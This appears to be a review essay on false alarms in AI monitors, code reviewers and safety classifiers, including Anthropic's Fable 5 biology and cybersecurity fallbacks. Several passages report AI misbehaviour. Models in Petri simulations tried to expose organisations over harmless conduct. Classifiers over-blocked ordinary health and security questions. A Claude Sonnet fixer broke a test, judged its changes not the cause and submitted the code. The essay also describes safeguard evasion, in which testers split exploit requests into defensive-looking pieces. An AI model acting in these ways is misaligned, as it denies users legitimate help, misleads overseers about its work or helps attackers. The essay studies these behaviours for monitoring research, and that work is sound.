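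The standard row comes from three runs, so it differs slightly from the counts above. The setting changed how often the detector raised a flag, but in all three settings it flagged vulnerable and repaired code at almost the same rate, so a flag was little evidence that the code was vulnerable.

Rajan attributes the false alarms to the model reacting to a dangerous operation, such as handling a web address, and missing the single added check that makes it safe. Rajan also argues that this many false alarms are acceptable in a security audit, where a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach. That would be reasonable if the flags helped identify the vulnerable code, but in this test they did not. The detector may do better on ordinary code with no dangerous operations, which the test did not include.

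### Looking harder

Accepting a flag from any one of several reviewers tends to add more false alarms than correct flags. In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) had three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) review 100 correct programs and 100 buggy ones. When a flag needed two votes out of three, the group flagged 98 buggy programs and 27 correct ones. When one vote was enough, it flagged 99 buggy programs and 54 correct ones.

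Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for vulnerabilities in which more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to argue against each finding. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often reviewers make such errors.

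Telling a reviewer to look again has a similar effect to loosening the voting rule. Pereira and colleagues ran the same model in two ways on the 174 pull requests in their hand-checked set. In one, the model reviewed the change once. In the other, it reviewed the change and then went back over its review with instructions to find bugs it had missed. The model that judged the comments counted a comment as noise if it was wrong, irrelevant or trivial. The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of other comments divided by the number of noise comments.

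| Model | Method | Known bugs found | Signal-to-noise ratio | Share of comments that were noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One pass | 27% | 5.11 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | Told to find missed bugs | 33% | 1.95 | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | One pass | 18% | 2.89 | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to find missed bugs | 28% | 0.91 | 52% |

Both models found more bugs on the second look, but the share of their comments that were noise doubled, to more than half for GPT-5-mini. Pereira and colleagues suspect that a small model has trouble concluding that there is nothing left to find. CR-Bench can't be used to test this because it has no clean changes, which is also why the last column shows a share of comments rather than a false-alarm rate.

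### Answers, reasoning and agents

The same trade-off appears when models monitor the work of other models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, matched 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with 1,505 acceptable responses to the same kinds of request. The misbehaviour falls into three groups:

- unsafe answers and insecure code;
- answers that a misleading hint has swayed;
- specification gaming, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is assessed instead of doing the task.

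The paper tested 22 models as monitors. Those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54), so part of the difference between models is how readily they flag. For four models, the paper gives exact results for two prompts, one that asks for only a verdict and one that also asks for quoted evidence.

| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
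|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Three of the four monitors raised more false alarms with the evidence prompt than with the simpler one, even though it told them to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient. Even Gemini with the simpler prompt flags bad responses at only 2.4 times the rate at which it flags acceptable ones. If 1% of responses were bad, about 2% of its flags would be correct. None of the four is a 2026 model, and newer models may do much better.

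False alarms were most common in the specification gaming group, where the four models flagged between 47% and 65% of acceptable responses with the simpler prompt. These clean cases are hard because the request contains a temptation to cheat, such as a bonus for finishing today. A monitor that reacts to the temptation will flag the response whether or not it contains cheating.

The labels are less reliable for some of the safety questions. Yang and colleagues took these questions from a dataset in which people chose the better of two replies to a harmful request, and they counted the preferred reply as acceptable. The preferred reply can still be harmful, so some of the false alarms on these questions may be correct flags.

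Agents can also see wrongdoing in harmless conduct when nobody has asked them to monitor anything. Anthropic tested 14 leading models with *Petri*, its open-source tool in which AI agents put other models through simulated situations. In some simulations, the model worked inside a fictional organisation and came across apparent misconduct. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that models sometimes tried to expose the organisation even when the supposed misconduct was harmless, such as discharging clean water into the ocean. Anthropic's researchers took this as a sign that the models were responding to cues in the story more than to actual harm. The reports give no rate for this behaviour, so they show that the mistake happens but not how often.

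### When the label is wrong

The main objection to all these figures is that some of the cases labeled clean contain faults. If a benchmark labels a faulty program correct and a reviewer finds the fault, the benchmark counts the finding as a false alarm.

Farrag found that faulty programs were often labelled correct in Jin and Chen's data. The tests supplied with the MBPP programs defined a checking function but never called it, so any program that loaded passed, including 252 of the buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs also cover only 91 different requirements, so a single faulty program labelled correct could count as several false alarms against the same model. Eight such programs appeared 46 times in total.

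Stronger tests removed these eight, but other faulty programs still passed. Farrag therefore examined all 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one of the six small models had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix. Of these, 77 had a real defect, and a model that rejected the program had often named it. For another 29, the requirement was too vague to decide whether the program was correct, and in 23 Farrag found nothing wrong. The remaining six kept an earlier classification.

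One MBPP task, for example, asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the official solution returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Other programs fail only on extreme inputs, such as integers too large for Java to store, and some teams would not call that a bug.

In total, 79 of the 424 programs in the clean set turned out to be defective. Correcting the labels lowered the six models' false-alarm rate a great deal:

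| Labels | Yes or no | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| After checking against stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Corrected, but ignoring faults at numeric limits | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| Fully corrected | 3.7% | 5.9% |

So most of the apparent false alarms came from faulty programs. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. A faulty program that every model accepted probably still counts as clean, so accepting it is scored as correct. Even at a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, about six flags in seven would be false if 1% of programs were faulty.

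Kadaboina's results suggest that label quality can strongly affect how often reviewers appear to flag correct code. With two votes needed for a flag, the three Claude models flagged 2 of 40 HumanEval programs labeled correct (5%) and 25 of 60 such MBPP programs (42%). Kadaboina reviewed the disputed cases and concluded that some of the flagged MBPP programs had real defects that the tests didn't catch. Anyone can check several of these disputes because they are mathematical, including one about the reciprocal roots of an equation and one about the area of a triangle in a semicircle. But only one person judged the cases, and the prompt was chosen using some of the same problems, so it may have suited one benchmark better than the other. The study therefore can't show how much of the gap between the benchmarks comes from bad labels.

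Wrong labels can also create misses. Mahmud removed six pairs whose "buggy" module worked and had failed its test only because of simulator quirks. Those six had accounted for half of all missed bugs. In the remaining pairs, all 12 models rejected the same "correct" module, which turned out not to match its specification.

The objection is much less convincing for Rajan's detector, which flagged 86 of 102 repaired samples. Some of those flags may have been right, because a repaired function can contain a second vulnerability. But for the detector's false-alarm rate to be below 10%, at least 85 of the 102 samples would have to contain one.

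## Does the training data cause the false alarms?

Training data causes some of the false alarms. A monitor trained mostly on problems learns to overestimate how common they are, and one trained without clean cases that look like problems tends to flag anything that resembles a problem. The overestimate is fairly easy to correct after training, but the lack of those clean cases is not. These two effects don't explain all false alarms, because general-purpose models not trained as monitors also flag most clean cases in some tests.

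### Learning the wrong base rate

A classifier trained on labelled examples usually outputs a probability, which depends on how common problems were in its training set. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), which varied the mix of classes used to train decision trees, explains that a model assigns more cases to a class when that class makes up more of its training data.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let x be an input, π the base rate in deployment and πt the base rate in the training set. In deployment, the odds that x contains a problem are

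deployment odds = [π/(1−π)] × [P(x | problem) / P(x | clean)]

The second factor, the likelihood ratio, is how much more often an input like x turns up among problem cases than among clean ones. In the training set, the same ratio multiplies different starting odds:

training odds = [πt/(1−πt)] × [P(x | problem) / P(x | clean)]

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the likelihood ratio and leaves the correction:

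deployment odds = training odds × [π/(1−π)] ÷ [πt/(1−πt)]

Suppose half of a monitor's training examples contained problems, and the monitor gives an input a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If one input in 1,000 has a problem in deployment, correcting for that lower rate changes the odds to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The score would have to be above 0.999 for a problem to be more likely than not.

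The correction lowers all the scores but keeps them in the same order, so it has the same effect as raising the threshold for a flag. A monitor needs no new clean examples if its only fault is the wrong base rate, though raising the threshold lowers recall.

The formula assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities for the training mix. It also assumes that clean and problem cases each look the same in both settings, and that only their proportions differ. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this kind of change prior probability shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which more patients are ill but the illness presumably looks the same as before.

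This assumption can easily fail for agents' logs. Abbasi and colleagues rely on it when they convert their results to a 2% attack rate, but they also tested detectors on different logs from those they were trained on. Detectors trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on AgentDojo, which is no better than guessing. One of these designs had reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. A base-rate correction could not fix the transferred detectors, because it would not change the order of their scores.

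The formula also doesn't help much with a general-purpose model that simply follows a prompt. Such a monitor has no labelled training set from which to take πt, and it often gives only a verdict.

### Removing clean examples

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Multi-Language Software Vulnerability Detection*, tested what happens when a training set loses most of its clean examples. They fine-tuned five open-weight models of about seven billion parameters to find vulnerable functions in Python, Java and JavaScript. They trained each model once on all the data and once on a balanced version, discarding non-vulnerable functions until there were as many vulnerable as non-vulnerable ones. For Python, this removed 94% of the non-vulnerable functions. The test sets stayed the same.

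These are the results for one of the models, CodeQwen1.5, trained as a classifier. The false-alarm rates follow from its precision and recall.

| Language | Vulnerable share before balancing | Recall, before and after | False-alarm rate, before and after | F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 6% | 0.5%, 67% | 0.1%, 49% | 0.01, 0.20 |
| Java | 9% | 5%, 50% | 1%, 22% | 0.08, 0.24 |
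| JavaScript | 34% | 61%, 61% | 24%, 21% | 0.44, 0.47 |

Balancing the Python data changes the training odds of a vulnerability from about 1:16 to 1:1. According to the correction formula, a function that the first model would score at 6% should then score about 50%, the usual threshold for flagging. Lowering the first model's threshold might have had much the same effect.

F1 rose for every model in Python and Java, whether Zhang and colleagues trained it as a classifier or trained it to write its answer in words. In JavaScript, where the data was already fairly balanced, F1 rose in four of the ten comparisons and fell in the other six.

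These gains are weak evidence of how the models would perform when vulnerabilities are rare. F1 combines recall with precision at the test set's base rate, which was 8.8% for Python, and it ignores correct null verdicts. A monitor that flagged every Python function would have an F1 of 0.16, far better than the original CodeQwen1.5 and only slightly worse than the balanced one. If one function in 1,000 were vulnerable, about one in 730 of the balanced model's flags would be correct.

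Each flag also became weaker evidence after balancing. A flag from the Python model had multiplied the odds of a vulnerability by about 3.5, but now multiplied them by only 1.4. The 3.5 is a rough estimate because it comes from about ten correct flags.

*Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar contrast between datasets. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on short functions from Devign, 44% of them vulnerable. It then flagged 62% of the vulnerable functions and 32% of the clean ones. When they used DiverseVul, where 4% are vulnerable, it flagged 6% of the vulnerable functions and 1.3% of the clean ones. They tested each version on functions from its own dataset, so other differences between the datasets may explain part of the gap.

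So the share of clean examples in training can greatly affect the false-alarm rate. But in these experiments it mostly changed how readily the model flagged any code, vulnerable or not.

### Learning shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that separates problem cases from clean ones in the training data but isn't what makes them problems. For example, a detector of planted instructions may learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack if no harmless text in its training data contains that word.

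Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, found that a small number of hard clean cases can remove such a shortcut. Their basic detector is a statistical model based on single words and pairs of words. After training on two collections of attacks and ordinary text, it flagged 65.2% of the harmless texts in NotInject, a set of 339 that contain words typical of attacks. After they added NotInject examples to the training data, it flagged 0.6%.

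A change in the training base rate can't easily explain this, because the training method gives clean cases and attacks equal total weight regardless of their numbers. The new training data did contain a different kind of clean case. F1 on BIPIA, one of the attack collections, fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73. However, the 0.6% probably overstates the improvement, since the new training examples and the test examples came from the same small set.

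Adding clean cases can make a detector miss substantially more attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) describes a detector for the same kind of attack, trained on data from applications and on ordinary chatbot conversations. Including the conversations greatly reduced false alarms on conversations. But it also lowered recall on the application data, measured at a strict false-alarm limit, from 70.9% to 53.7%.

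The choice of clean examples also affects how hard the task looks. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 84% when the clean functions were ordinary ones and 66% when they were patched versions of the vulnerable ones. If half of the functions in the second test were vulnerable, flagging every function would have given an F1 of about 67%.

### Cyber-JEV

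In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran into a shortcut while trying to make up for a shortage of vulnerable examples. They wanted to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, to give each function a vulnerability score. After removing everything related to their test data, they had 197 vulnerable functions and 5,026 clean ones from three standard datasets. They could add 3,357 vulnerable functions from 17 archives of security fixes, but the records they took from those archives included no clean functions.

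In the simple mix of the two sources, every function from the archives was vulnerable, so the model could do well in training by recognising the formatting and naming habits of those projects. On a scale where 100% means that a function's source completely determines its label, the mixed data scored 87.3%. The resulting model had an AUROC of 0.602 on the test set, lower than the 0.688 from ranking functions by length alone.

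To measure the false alarms, Zhao and colleagues set aside 1,924 functions from the same files as the archives' vulnerable functions. The security fixes had left these functions unchanged, so the team treated them as harmless, though nobody had checked them individually. The model flagged 94.0% of them.

Next they added the patched version of each vulnerable function where they could recover it. The model still flagged 89.9% of the harmless functions. One likely reason is that, even with these additions, 56% of the functions from the archives were vulnerable, compared with 4% of those from the standard datasets, so a function's source still strongly predicted whether it was vulnerable. The model also can't learn much from a patched function about what the ordinary functions around it look like.

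The full design puts functions into matched groups. Each group combines a vulnerable function with its patched version and with at most two others from that file that the fix left unchanged. Training then combines two tasks. The model learns to classify functions using only the standard datasets, and within each group it learns to score the vulnerable function above the others. If s₀ is the score of the vulnerable function and s₁ to sₘ are the scores of the rest, the ranking task minimises

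log(exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₘ)) − s₀

Suppose a project's style adds the same amount, a, to every score in the group. The logarithm and s₀ both rise by a, so their difference stays the same. Recognising the project no longer helps the model, so it has to learn how the functions within a group differ.

With this design, the model flagged 41.5% of the 1,924 harmless functions, less than half the original rate but still far too high for alerts that someone has to read. On the main test set, at a threshold chosen beforehand, an average of five such models found 301 of 322 vulnerable functions but also flagged 52% of the clean ones. Its AUROC was 0.814, only slightly above the 0.804 of models trained on the standard datasets alone. Leaving out the archives would therefore have recovered most of the accuracy lost by naive mixing.

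The matched groups did more to help the model tell vulnerable code from the patched version, but the model was still weak at this. The table shows how often the model scored the vulnerable version higher in three sets of pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training | 271 pairs | 72 pairs | 309 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.5% | 22.2% | 34.0% |
| Standard datasets only | 32.8% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
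| Groups with unchanged functions only | 35.4% | 34.7% | 35.6% |
| Groups with patched versions only | 55.7% | 80.6% | 63.1% |
| Full groups | 47.6% | 62.5% | 52.4% |

After training on the standard datasets alone, the model usually gave the patched version the higher score. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it mistook added safety checks for signs of danger. Training on patched versions reduced this error, but adding unchanged functions to the groups brought part of it back. When the team trained a model to classify all 39,402 of their unchanged functions as clean, the first figure fell to 37.6%. More clean examples can therefore make a monitor worse at judging the hard ones.

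### Critics trained on inserted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT is an early example of a reviewer trained mostly on faulty work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The programmers described each bug and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers then trained one model to predict the programmers' ratings, and trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques that the first model scored highly.

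The team inserted a bug into most of the training examples but left some code unmodified. They inserted bugs partly because many of ChatGPT's answers contain no serious fault, and they thought such answers were less useful for improving critiques.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the paid reviewers did, but it also produced more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The team could adjust this balance with a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and picked one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage criticised. The procedure made the model begin by quoting a passage to criticise, which made it hard for the model to report no problem.

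CriticGPT was trained mostly on faulty code, yet it invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, which didn't have this training. The training therefore reduced the problem here, probably because the raters marked down false claims. The two main test sets contained only code with known bugs, so they don't measure how often CriticGPT flagged clean code.

In a separate test, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Some of the other reported problems may have been real but minor.

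The team also trained critics only on unmodified code, and those critics did much worse at finding bugs. Unmodified code often has bugs of its own, so this result doesn't show that clean examples do harm. The team suspected that raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to compare a critique with.

Later work has focused on how to reward a critique. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found it hard to work out which parts of a critique had led to its reward, and switched to a training method that doesn't need to predict a critique's value. *RefCritic* (2025), which trained critics partly on whether their feedback improved the answer, reports that they became better at locating real errors. *ReCrit* (2026) also rewards a critic when a correct solution stays correct. These changes may well reduce false alarms, but none of the papers tests the effect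 of changing the share of clean examples.

### Other explanations

Some false alarms come from the prompt. The earlier tests of code reviewers showed that asking a model for an explanation and a fix can make it reject far more correct programs, with no change to its training.

General-purpose models that weren't trained as monitors can also over-flag. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) gave language models a few examples in the prompt and had them look for money laundering in simulated bank transactions. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B flagged 85% of the illicit transactions, but also 87% of the legitimate ones. Conventional statistical models trained on the task flagged 57% of the illicit transactions and only 5% of the legitimate ones.

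In that case, training on labelled data was associated with far fewer false alarms. But models without this training don't always flag too much. In the Python test by Zhang and colleagues, CodeGemma with a plain prompt flagged about 90% of clean functions, while DeepSeek-Coder flagged about 10%. Each model flagged vulnerable functions at nearly the same rate as clean ones, so neither could really tell them apart.

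This inability may be the main cause of false alarms on difficult code. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested models on vulnerable Linux kernel code and its patched versions, and also fine-tuned three models on each of five datasets. The table below shows some of the results. Its last column gives upper limits because it counts any failure to answer as a flag.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Vulnerable code flagged | Patched code flagged |
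|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Nothing | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Nothing | 6% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 31% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PrimeVul | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | VDISC | 90% | 93% |

Llama flagged a third of the code before fine-tuning and almost none or almost all of it afterward, depending on the dataset, but it never learned to separate vulnerable code from patched code. Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that each model's original bias matters more than its fine-tuning data. The Llama results don't fit that conclusion very well, since two datasets moved the same model to opposite extremes. But VDISC had a different effect on Qwen3-4B, which flagged only 45% of the vulnerable code after training on it. The starting model and the data both seem to matter.

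The labels are a more likely explanation for the difference between the two Llama versions than the share of clean examples. VDISC takes its labels from the warnings of automatic code checkers, which are often wrong, while PrimeVul's come from real security fixes. The share of clean examples was roughly half for both versions, because Zibaeirad and Vieira repeated each vulnerable function, which were rare in both datasets, 15 to 20 times. All of these models are small or old, and a current one might separate the pairs better.

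The way examples are labeled can change the false-alarm rate even when the numbers of clean and problem examples stay the same. *CompanionSafe* (2026) trained two versions of a filter for AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner). Both versions learned from 6,813 safe and 10,033 unsafe examples. One used whole conversations, so an unsafe example could include many harmless turns before anything went wrong. The other attached the label to the first offending turn. The false-alarm rate was 45.9% with whole conversations and 27.1% with the more precise labels.

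A monitor trained on wrong labels can also learn to raise false alarms, as LineVul did from BigVul's mislabelled functions. Zhang and colleagues labelled their data by the same rule as BigVul, so wrong labels may also have caused some of their models' flags.

### The experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of the share of clean examples, researchers would train the same model several times on verified data, changing only that share. They would keep the total number of examples, the kinds of problem and the training settings fixed. They would then test every version on the same verified cases, including some from a source not used in training.

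The comparison should use the whole ROC curve as well as the false-alarm rate at the usual threshold. If the versions differ only in the base rate they have learned, their curves will be nearly identical and the correction formula will remove most of the difference in false alarms. If the extra clean examples teach the model to recognise harmless inputs, the curve will improve. Repeating the experiment with different proportions of ordinary and hard clean examples would show whether the kind of example matters more than the number.

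Nobody seems to have run all of this on a language-model monitor. Jiang et al. came closest. They resampled DiverseVul and Draper (also called VDISC) to vary the share of vulnerable functions. Their labels came from security fixes and automatic checkers, and their main measure was F1. Zhang et al. compared only two shares, and their balanced sets were also much smaller. Hashmi et al. and Zhao et al. changed the kind of clean case, which had a large effect, but they did not vary the share separately.

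A small version would already be possible with AgentDrift's ordinary and hard clean logs, once researchers had removed quirks such as the token "2026".

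## What do false alarms cost, and when is the cost worth paying?

In most uses of a monitor, a false alarm does far less harm than a miss, so it can be right to accept many false alarms. How many depends on how many times worse a miss is. But false alarms can also lead to misses. People who read mostly false flags may get worse at spotting the real ones, and the exceptions they add to reduce false flags can hide later problems.

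### The threshold for a flag

Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. If an input has probability p of containing a problem, flagging it costs (1 − p)C_F on average, and letting it through costs pC_M. Flagging is cheaper when pC_M is greater than (1 − p)C_F, which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 500 times as bad, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%.

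Suppose a monitor estimates a 5% probability that an agent's log contains a hijack. Whether the monitor should flag the log depends on what happens after a flag. The cost ratios below are invented.

| What a flag does | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Flag this log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the log to a list that someone reads later | 500 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Pauses the agent until its user confirms | 50 | 2% | Yes |
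| Cancels the task and locks the account | 5 | 17% | No |

The same threshold applies to precision, so a monitor is better than none if its precision is above C_F / (C_F + C_M). At a 1% failure rate, for example, Naagarajan and Streif's detector is worth using if a missed failure is more than about sixteen times as bad as a wasted review.

That isn't enough to justify a monitor, because people could also review every input. When a monitor's flags carry almost no information, as with Rajan's detector, unflagged inputs are about as likely to contain a problem as flagged ones. If missing a problem is harmful enough to justify reviewing the flagged inputs, it also justifies reviewing the rest.

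The rule depends on accurate probabilities, which monitors often don't provide, and on an estimate of the harm from a rare catastrophe, which is usually a guess. The rule also assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful, however many came before it.

### Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic had to make this choice when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate classifiers check each request, and if one detects a restricted subject, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, this was the older Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners can use it.

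At launch, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model. Anthropic's previous classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, which it no longer thought was enough because well-funded attackers might want help with dangerous research and the models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell better than specialised protein models did. Such predictions are useful for gene therapy, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

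The alternative, waiting for a more precise classifier, would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, because Anthropic thought a miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, and the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic reduced the harm of false alarms by giving users a weaker model's answer instead of none.

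Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions across all uses of the model, but the rate was far higher for health questions. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (2026), Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues entered 500 questions from a public set of health searches into Fable 5 between June 9 and 12. The classifiers sent 243 of them (48.6%) to the older model.

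| Kind of question | Sent to the older model |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 |
| Diagnosis or treatment, any subject | 1 of 55 |
| Contains the word "survive" | 21 of 22 |

The question "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" went to the older model, while Fable 5 fully answered the same question about high blood pressure. The classifiers may have been reacting to words that medicine shares with biology, but the study couldn't separate the effect of a question's wording from the effect of its subject. The 500 questions came from ordinary health searches, but nobody independently checked that they were all harmless.

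Adiniaev and colleagues didn't record whether the older model then gave a useful answer, so these are not refusals. They were more concerned about 21 other answers that a safety interruption cut off partway. Someone who reads half an answer about a symptom may miss the warning in the other half, so a false alarm can do harm.

Other users complained too. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Mike Famulare, who models the spread of diseases, was switched to the older model at the start of nearly every coding session. In one session, he had typed only "hello". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, calls the overblocking a running joke and says some sessions stopped mid-task.

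In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data made from these rules. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

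The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, both correct and mistaken. If the new classifier still caught everything the old one correctly caught, at most 15% of the old fallbacks were requests Anthropic now wanted to block.

Much of the improvement probably came from the policy change. At launch, Anthropic wanted to block nearly all biology, so a classifier that blocked a question about lab results was working as intended. Anthropic changed the rules and the training data together, so we can't tell from the 85% figure how much the new data helped.

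Whether a block counts as a false alarm also depends on the policy. A vaccine researcher whose request still goes to the less capable model may be doing harmless work, but under Anthropic's rules the classifier is correct to block it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the company charges users for requests that the biology classifier blocks before any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. The help page also says biology was among the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026.

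In its August announcement, Anthropic gave no miss rate for the old biology classifier or the new one. It said only that it had verified that the new one would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release has a section on testing the cybersecurity safeguards but no equivalent section for biology.

Outsiders can't tell from the 85% figure alone whether the change was worth making, because they don't have a miss rate. If the change prevented 10,000 false alarms for every additional harmful request it let through, it would be worthwhile only if one miss did less harm than 10,000 false alarms. The change may well have been worthwhile, since so many of the blocked questions were about everyday health.

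### The cybersecurity safeguards

A miss in cybersecurity had serious consequences for Anthropic. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and one other model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

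Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything described in the report. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, a miss that gave attackers no new abilities took its best model off the market for more than two weeks. A company that faces this risk has reason to set a lower threshold than the direct harm alone would justify.

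Security workers bore much of the burden of false alarms. SecurityBrief quotes one whose team found that terms central to defensive work, such as "CVE" (an entry in a public list of known vulnerabilities), often triggered the safeguards. A team that asks about security all day will see far more fallbacks than the average user.

Anthropic relaxed these safeguards in September, when it released Fable 5.1. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that it is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to search. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the change as a 60%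 reduction in false positives, which is a different measure because some interventions are correct. Here too, part of the reduction came from allowing something that Anthropic used to block.

Unlike the August announcement, the September system card includes a recall test, though only for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the top score, meaning they flagged essentially every harmful example. A test this easy can show that a change did no obvious damage, but it can't detect small losses in recall.

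Outside testers also found that harmless requests can add up to a harmful one. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce exploits. In ten sessions, its testers split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 helped with them. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

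### When an AI agent acts on the flag

A programmer loses a few minutes to a wrong comment on a code change if they recognise the mistake and ignore it. The comment can do more harm if an AI agent acts on it automatically.

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, tests this kind of automated pipeline. One agent writes a patch, another reviews it, and a third, the fixer, responds to the review. For one experiment, Imbue chose 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues with eight. After the fixer responded, one of the 15 no longer passed.

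With one failure in 15, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. Most of the comments weren't really false alarms, either. Six of the eight patches drew requests for more tests, which are reasonable even when the code is correct. The other two drew comments about real errors or possible edge cases.

Another of Imbue's examples shows how a reasonable comment can lead to damage. Claude Opus had correctly fixed a bug in how a web browser reads colours, and the reviewer asked for tests. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model used as the fixer, added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. Sonnet noticed the failure, decided that its changes were not the cause, and submitted the code.

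Longer comments made this worse. Imbue compared full reviews with short summaries over 64 trials:

| Fixer | Comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |

In one task, Sonnet changed four lines when given a summary of the review, and the patch still passed 16 of 17 tests. When given the full review, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the patch passed only eight tests.

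When Imbue told the fixer to address an issue only if it was confident, or to skip any issue it couldn't fix safely, Sonnet made smaller changes and the worst failures stopped. Opus had rarely overreached, so its behaviour hardly changed.

Across the wider experiment, review did not change the average test score by a statistically significant amount. It helped with some patches, and some of the other changes improved the code in ways the tests didn't measure.

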